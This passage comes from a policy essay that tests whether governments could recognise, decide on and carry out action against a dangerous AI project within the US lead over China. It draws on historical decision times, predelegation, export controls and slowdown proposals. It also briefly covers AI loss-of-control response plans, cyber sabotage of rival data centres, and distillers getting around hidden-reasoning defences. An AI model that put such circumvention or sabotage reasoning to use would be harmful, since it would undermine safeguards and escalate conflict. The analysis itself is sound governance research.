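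The incident channel with China is at an even earlier stage. The White House announcement gave no starting date, and neither side has specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff. The governments planned to talk again in November, but it is unclear whether they did.

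In a crisis, a working channel could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would be much less useful for learning how close a Chinese laboratory was to a dangerous capability, because a laboratory can progress rapidly without causing an incident. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow.

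| Case | Recognition time | Decision time | Execution time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At most three days, including the decision | Within the same three days | About a day or less |
| Lifting that order | Not applicable | 14 days to partial relief, 18 to full relief | One day for Fable 5 |
| Medicare breach | 83 days to the first notice, 92 to the prime minister's office | 52 more days to accept the review's recommendations | Legislation planned for 2027 |
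| Hugging Face attack | Three to five days to public disclosure | 75 days to a voluntary accord, with no binding order | Task force report due 1 February 2027 |
| US–China incident channel | Not measurable | Agreed on 25 September 2026 | No starting date announced |

Only the first two rows show a completed, binding decision. The 52 days in Australia ended with a promise to legislate, and the accord in Washington has no legal force, so by a strict definition neither case had reached a decision by those dates.

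### How far the fast tool reaches

A state can evidently act within days to stop a domestic company from offering a model, at least if the company obeys. Lutnick already had a legal power that he could use without involving other departments, and Anthropic could turn the models off itself. No official had to find the target, get into its network or consider whether it would retaliate.

Even within the United States, the order did less than a government would need to do about a dangerous project. It restricted who could use two finished models, but Anthropic kept the weights, and its American employees could go on working, presumably on the next model as well. To stop a second American laboratory from building a dangerous system, the government would have to halt its training runs. Export law seems even less suited to that than to restricting Fable 5, since a company that trains a model in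 Texas with American staff sends nothing abroad. The government might find other powers, but none of these cases tested them.

None of the cases shows how long the United States would take to authorise action against a foreign developer either. The Commerce Department cannot order Moonshot to switch anything off, but it could send "is informed" letters to the American companies that Moonshot depends on. Such letters about chip sales to China were routine before anybody used one against Anthropic, and they could cut off new chips quickly. They might also stop Chinese laboratories from distilling American models or renting computing power, although the doubts about whether access is an export would apply again to both. These measures would lengthen the lead by slowing a follower, but they would not stop a laboratory that already had enough chips to finish.

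A government with a fast tool may also choose not to use it on foreign targets. S&P Global cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, that Kessler's bureau had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. In the same month, the chairmen of four congressional committees had asked the bureau to act on high-risk technologies such as chipmaking equipment and undersea cables, and one congressman complained in July 2026 that it still had not done so. A shortage of legal powers does not explain why a bureau that could shut down an American company's best models over a single report went nine months without blacklisting anyone abroad. Washington was negotiating with Beijing over trade for part of that time, which may explain some of the restraint.

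## Does the lead outlast the decision, and can preparation change the answer?

If the United States still had its present lead of about 200 days over China when AI became dangerous, a willing government with a prepared operation could act in time, but only narrowly if its departments disagreed. If the rival were six or seven weeks behind, the government would have to decide as fast as Kennedy did in 1962 and might still be a few days late. Both results come from putting the recorded decision times into the timing test, and they also depend on how long leaders take to accept the danger and how long the approved operation takes.

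### The timing test with numbers

The shortest window in the table below, 40 days, is the lead in the toy model when the follower speeds up on the same day as the leader. Fifty days is about how long a model typically keeps first place on Epoch AI's index, and 200 days is close to the usual estimate of the American lead over China. The longest window, about 18 months, is the lead in the toy model when the follower never speeds up. All four figures are leads, so using them as windows assumes that the leader's AI is ready to use against rivals from the first day.

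The decision itself takes a week in a crisis, as when Kennedy signed the quarantine order, and five months when departments disagree, as when Truman decided on the hydrogen bomb. Alliance decisions and preventive attacks take longest, from the seven months before NATO first ordered air strikes over Kosovo to the 20 months Washington took to decide against attacking China's nuclear programme. Recognition takes 30 days and execution five in every case. Both figures come from the Cuban missile crisis, when a month passed between the arrival of the first missiles and Kennedy's briefing, and Khrushchev gave way five days after Kennedy signed the order. If a month is 30 days, the three stages together take the state 42 days in a crisis, 185 when its departments disagree, and 245 to 635 for an alliance decision or a preventive attack.

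| Window | Crisis decision (42 days in all) | Contested interagency decision (185 days) | Alliance or preventive decision (245 to 635 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | Fails by 2 days, because of recognition | Fails by 145 days, because of the decision | Fails by at least 205 days, because of the decision |
| 50 days | Passes by 8 days, if recognition takes under 38 days | Fails by 135 days, because of the decision | Fails by at least 195 days, because of the decision |
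| 200 days | Passes by 158 days, if execution takes under five months | Passes by 15 days, if execution takes under 20 days | Fails by at least 45 days, because of the decision |
| 18 months | Passes by 498 days, if execution takes under 16 months | Passes by 355 days, if execution takes under a year | Passes by 295 days at NATO's speed, fails by 95 at the speed of the China decision |

The five-month column slightly overstates the decision time. Truman gave his order 155 days after the Soviet test, but Washington spent the first 25 days confirming and announcing the test, which the table counts separately as recognition. That leaves 130 days for the decision instead of the table's 150, which would raise the margin for a 200-day lead from 15 days to 35.

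Allowing only five days for execution is a much more generous assumption. American warships were already near Cuba when Kennedy decided, whereas Stuxnet probably took at least a year from the start of planning. If sabotaging an AI project also took a year, a government that decided in a week would need 402 days and would finish in time only with the 18-month window in the bottom row. A government that deliberated for five months would need 545 days and miss that window by five days.

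Recognition could also take longer than in 1962. The Australian prime minister's office learned of the Medicare breach after 92 days. With that delay, even a crisis decision would take 104 days in all, and the five-month decision would no longer fit within 200 days.

The leader also needs time to check and adapt its AI. If this takes a month, the windows shrink to 10 days, 20 days, 170 days and 17 months. A crisis decision is then too slow for the top two rows, and the contested interagency decision misses the 170-day window by 15 days.

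The two short windows mostly concern other American laboratories, which a legal order can reach within days, as the Fable 5 order showed. A government would have more difficulty if a foreign laboratory were only six weeks behind, because it would have to use its slower instruments in the shortest window.

### When technology speeds up and governments do not

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate the problem in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. On that timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis, in late 1928, lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They also quote Robert Kennedy on having to decide within 24 hours.

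MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would speed up research while leaving human brains, terms of office and parliamentary calendars much as they are. If research and human decision-making both sped up tenfold, history would take the same course, only sooner. To illustrate the mismatch, they suggest imagining the last century with all its technology but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Decision-makers would have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act on it.

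The argument for acceleration is based on growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The cost of running AI of a given quality falls about tenfold each year, and the computing power available to run it grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would begin to grow at roughly the same rate as the AI workforce. This assumes that the trends continue until then, and 25 times as many researchers would not necessarily make 25 times as much progress. Anthropic estimated in August 2026 that its own research had sped up less than twofold. At twice the normal speed, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would still have lasted six and a half days.

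As in the toy model, whether the window shrinks depends on how much the follower speeds up. But a tenfold acceleration would cause trouble even if the window stayed the same length, because the facts would change while the government deliberated. In the 42 days of a crisis decision, AI would advance as much as it previously did in about 14 months. In 185 days, it would advance by five years at the old pace, so the system described in the first briefing would be long obsolete when the operation began.

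### Would AI advisers speed up the decision?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think human thought and institutional schedules would slow government decisions even if governments had better AI too. Such AI could draft options, check intelligence and predict a rival's response in minutes, and they expect it to help significantly.

The hydrogen bomb decision suggests how much time AI could save. Suppose half of the decision's five months was staff work that AI could have done instantly. The whole process would then take 110 days instead of 185, which fits comfortably into a 200-day window. To fit the process into 50 days, AI would have to cut the decision itself from 150 days to under 15. That seems unlikely, because Truman's advisers already had enough papers, and writing them faster would not have resolved their disagreement about what the United States should do.

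The Chinese case supports the reply more strongly. Robert Johnson needed more than a year to show that a Chinese bomb was less dangerous than Kennedy feared, and a good AI might have produced much of his analysis in an afternoon. AI advisers may therefore do more to improve quick decisions than to shorten contested ones.

Officials would also need access to AI advisers and confidence in them. Forethought noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful models. In January 2026, the Pentagon told its organisations to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, according to Enow's *The 30-Day problem*. That could take up most of a 40-day window, and the deadline doesn't help with a model that its developer has not released. Leaders choose human advisers partly for loyalty and may do the same with an AI, following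 only the advice they like. They would have a better reason for caution if the AI came from the leading laboratory, which would gain from action against its competitors.

### Starting before the window opens

A government could do some of the work early. If it begins before the leader's AI is ready for use, it passes the test when

recognition time + decision time + execution time − head start < window

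A contested interagency decision would fit into a 50-day window if the government began work on it more than 135 days before the AI it needs exists. But it would then have to begin based on a forecast.

Agreed warning signs could make such a forecast easier to accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance is modest, officials may never agree that something serious is happening. They propose naming a "trigger point" beforehand, such as AI having automated half of the work of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic claims that Claude led 26% of its research in August 2026, so such a trigger might not be far off, though leading supervised work is not the same as automating it. A government would want independent measurements. It would also need measurements of the follower's progress, which Chinese laboratories are unlikely to supply.

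Plans can save time after the trigger. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), one of the few works on the subject, studies the American government's ability to detect, prevent and respond to AI threats to national security. It recommends explicit plans for different threats and advisers who can quickly brief senior officials, especially on unintuitive dangers such as loss of control. It also suggests that officials may need to know where the major data centres are and have a way to shut one down quickly.

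Others have added parts of such a plan. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the federal government improve its awareness of AI risks, its ability to adapt policy and its readiness for incidents. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for comprehensive response protocols. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds very little work on what to do once an AI is operating outside human control, and proposes a framework for containing it and neutralising the threat.

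The Strategist, an Australian security publication, warns against relying on existing cyberattack plans in an AI crisis. An AI that coaches someone in making a biological weapon has not breached any computer, so a cyber plan may put the wrong people in charge. It also says AI developers and emergency managers should meet before a crisis. The Medicare breach supports this, since OpenAI sent its warning to a mailbox for the public.

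This literature deals mostly with accidents and misuse. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), for instance, defines a catastrophe as at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and notes that this definition fits both China's disaster plan and a Californian law. A common definition would help two governments talk about an accident, but neither could use it to decide when to act against a project that had not yet hurt anyone.

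*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) classes preparing cyberattacks on rivals' data centres as a "tame" problem, with a clear goal that engineers can work towards. Deciding how far to escalate, signalling intentions and watching rival projects are "wicked" problems, which have no final solution. On this view, a government could have the means of attack ready long before it agreed when to use them. That would still help a great deal, because lacking the means can add a year to the total time needed.

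Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build expertise and flexible legal powers now, without imposing heavy rules yet, because waiting for certainty may leave too little time to prepare. They expect the cost to fall mainly on taxpayers rather than AI companies. Their proposal helps with timing because a government can hire experts and define emergency powers before agreeing on how dangerous AI is. It does less to overcome governments' reluctance to use those powers.

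### Eisenhower's standing orders

Predelegation goes further, because the top leader no longer has to make the decision. President Dwight Eisenhower used it for nuclear weapons. He approved instructions for air defence in the mid-1950s and later wanted broader ones in case a Soviet attack left no time to reach him. Burr (2001) reproduces the declassified instructions, which gave a few top commanders authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions.

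The attack had to be major, such as missiles launched at the United States or a large assault on American forces abroad. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or his successor. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* shows that officers also had to authenticate a nuclear attack on the United States through procedures the president had approved. But an attack on American forces overseas did not have to be nuclear, so if Soviet-bloc tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war.

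Eisenhower authorised the drafting of instructions for predelegating the authority to use nuclear weapons in May 1957 and approved them in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). It took about two and a half years to prepare for a decision that might have to be made in minutes. According to Burr, Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". Eisenhower thought giving it to a local commander would go too far. Yet Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, passed it down to lower-ranking officers because communications failed so often.

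The precedent shows that a president can delegate even the most serious decision, but it gives weaker support for delegating an attack on an AI laboratory. Eisenhower's commanders were to respond to an attack that had already begun. Someone with standing orders about a rival's AI would have to judge how capable it was and what it might do later. NATO's authorisation for Solana to start bombing Serbia is a closer precedent, because it covered action against a country that had not attacked any member. But that authorisation depended on peace talks failing, which everyone could see.

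How much each kind of preparation helps depends on which step was slow without it. In the next table, an accepted warning sign cuts recognition from 30 days to two, as the photographs did in 1962, and predelegation cuts the decision to one day.

| Preparation | Total with a crisis decision | Total with a contested interagency decision |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared operation only | 42 days | 185 days |
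| Prepared operation and warning sign | 14 days | 157 days |
| Prepared operation and predelegation | 36 days | 36 days |
| All of these | 8 days | 8 days |
| No prepared operation | 402 days | 545 days |

If a president would decide in a week anyway, the warning sign saves 28 days and predelegation saves only six. If the departments would otherwise argue for five months, predelegation saves 149 days, but it does so by skipping the argument, during which they might have discovered that the attack was a mistake.

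Predelegation is easiest to defend for steps a government can reverse. An official could have standing authority to stop chip shipments or suspend a foreign laboratory's access to American cloud computing at the trigger point, while the president would still decide whether to use sabotage or force. Such orders would at least start slowing the project while the president decided.

### Making the lead longer

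A government can also try to make the lead last longer, and security probably comes first. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can take it over by stealing model weights or research secrets. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND study that found the leading laboratories were not on track to protect themselves against a state. A theft just before the decision could shorten a 200-day window to a few weeks, and the government might not know that it had happened.

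Export controls work more slowly, because Chinese laboratories would keep the chips they already had. By the Institute for Progress's rule of thumb, each doubling of the computing advantage adds 3.25 months to the lead, so halving the computing power of Chinese laboratories would gradually add about 100 days. With the full extension, an alliance decision at the speed of NATO's first Kosovo order would fit into the window with about 55 days to spare.

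The size of the computing advantage is disputed. Parrack puts it at nine to one between the United States and China, but only about 3.5 to one between a leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart. He estimates that the 3.5 to one advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly its square root. The Institute for Progress uses a ratio of 16 to one, which implies a much longer lead. With a ratio of 3.5, the institute's rule would give a lead of less than six months even without distillation, shorter than most measurements of the gap. The two estimates may count different groups of laboratories, but the discrepancy makes any precise promise about export controls hard to believe.

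Limiting how quickly rivals can copy the leader could matter about as much. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillers, customers who harvest answers to train their own models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now get 90 to 99% less data. At OpenAI, testers who tried to recover hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time before the new defences and less than 1% afterwards.

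These figures come from the companies, and distillers can get around the defences. A Chinese grey market resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sellers also offer their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When an AI writes software, the user can still see its actions, such as the files it edits, and can test whether the code works. In ChinaTalk's view, coding is where Chinese laboratories have borrowed most. That is a concern because coding skill helps with both AI research and hacking.

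If distillation stopped completely and the lead grew to 13 months, a contested interagency decision would pass the test with about 200 days to spare. A deliberation as long as the one over China's bomb would still take too long. None of these measures does much unless the government adopts them in the years before the window opens.

### Slowing down spends the lead

The leader may want to use the same months for safety. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers slow down so that safety work could catch up. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. But in a passage that Qian quotes, he says the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own. If they slow down more than the lead allows, Chinese projects that have not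 slowed will pull ahead.

A 200-day lead is too short for a full year of safety work, let alone a government decision afterwards. If the leader delays crossing the dangerous threshold by 90 days and the rival keeps its pace, the rival crosses it 110 days after the leader instead of 200. A government that starts a contested interagency decision when the leader crosses the threshold would then finish 75 days after the rival has crossed it.

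The delay doesn't reduce the government's margin if the government starts work when the slowdown starts. By the time the leader crosses the threshold, the government has used 90 of the 185 days it needs. It needs 95 more and has 110, so the margin is still 15 days. Announcing the slowdown in advance might even shorten recognition, since officials have a reason to take a company's warning seriously when it gives up revenue for safety.

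Slowing down may also shrink the lead less than Amodei's warning implies. ChinaTalk argues that when American laboratories delay their releases, followers have fewer new models to learn from, so the gap might hold steady or even grow. If the laboratories instead gave up half their computing power, they would eventually lose about 100 days under the 3.25-month rule, half of the present lead. Parrack adds that racing causes delays too, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

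These arguments suggest that the US could slow down briefly without losing its lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks a short slowdown would not be enough. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would probably require an agreement with China. If he is right about how long the safety work would take, faster government decisions can't make up the difference, because they could save only weeks or months.

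### What haste would cost

A government that is ready to act quickly can also act on a false alarm. If officials check for the trigger every month and each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over three years is 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52%. If the government halts chip exports in response, it can apologise and resume them, much as Washington lifted the Fable 5 order after 18 days. If it sabotages a rival instead, the rival may retaliate before anyone finds the mistake. A trigger early enough to give a long head start would probably produce more false alarms, because it would have to rely on weaker signs.

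Amodei wants governments to respond faster, but he writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that they have grave powers and that it is usually best if they don't use them too hastily. He supports a power to block dangerous AI models, but only for four specific risks and with protection against political favouritism. Enow similarly suggests that elected representatives set limits, expert bodies decide quickly within them, and others audit the decisions later. This could work for domestic regulation, but it is harder to imagine for covert action abroad, where few people may know that a decision exists.

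Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read his instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allies would learn of the instructions and restrict American weapons or expel American forces. Scholars first mentioned the arrangement publicly in the early 1980s, more than 20 years later. Voters and allies therefore had no say in an order that could have started a nuclear war on their territory. For AI, a time limit and mandatory review by a few members of Congress would reduce this problem with little delay.

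Preparation could also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that one state's pursuit of a decisive AI advantage could "tempt rivals to act before their window closes". They expect states to respond with spying, hidden sabotage, open cyberattacks and, in the worst case, missiles aimed at data centres. They call the resulting deterrence *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, in which no state dares to seek dominance because others would disable its project.

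The same reasoning applies to quick decisions. Beijing has time to negotiate or improve its defences if it believes that Washington needs six months to authorise sabotage, but it may prefer to strike American data centres first if it believes that Washington could act within eight days of a secret trigger. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds that such an attack would have to come before the leader finished its system, and that a limited cyber or conventional attack could tempt a rival that thought it could keep the war small.

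Lebow found that states often let such opportunities pass, so a rival's attack is far from certain. Sabotage has also been harder than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. Stuxnet, which they cite as a model, took years and only delayed Iran's nuclear program. But a government whose own plans rely on fast, AI-assisted sabotage cannot assume that sabotage would be slow and difficult for its rival.

A longer lead has a similar drawback, since it may make a rival more likely to attack. According to Katzke and Futerman, a rival that knows what is at stake and can see the leader's project is less likely to attack if it thinks it can still win the race. But a race that close leaves governments little time to decide. Chip controls and better security would give Washington more time, but also give Beijing more reason to fear the result.

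Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make their escalation steps clear to one another, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody has to rely on spying alone to judge a project. This clarity conflicts with the secrecy that sabotage needs. A government could publish the trigger and its first, reversible responses while keeping the details of later ones secret. A rival would then know which projects would bring a response, but it would also know what to hide.
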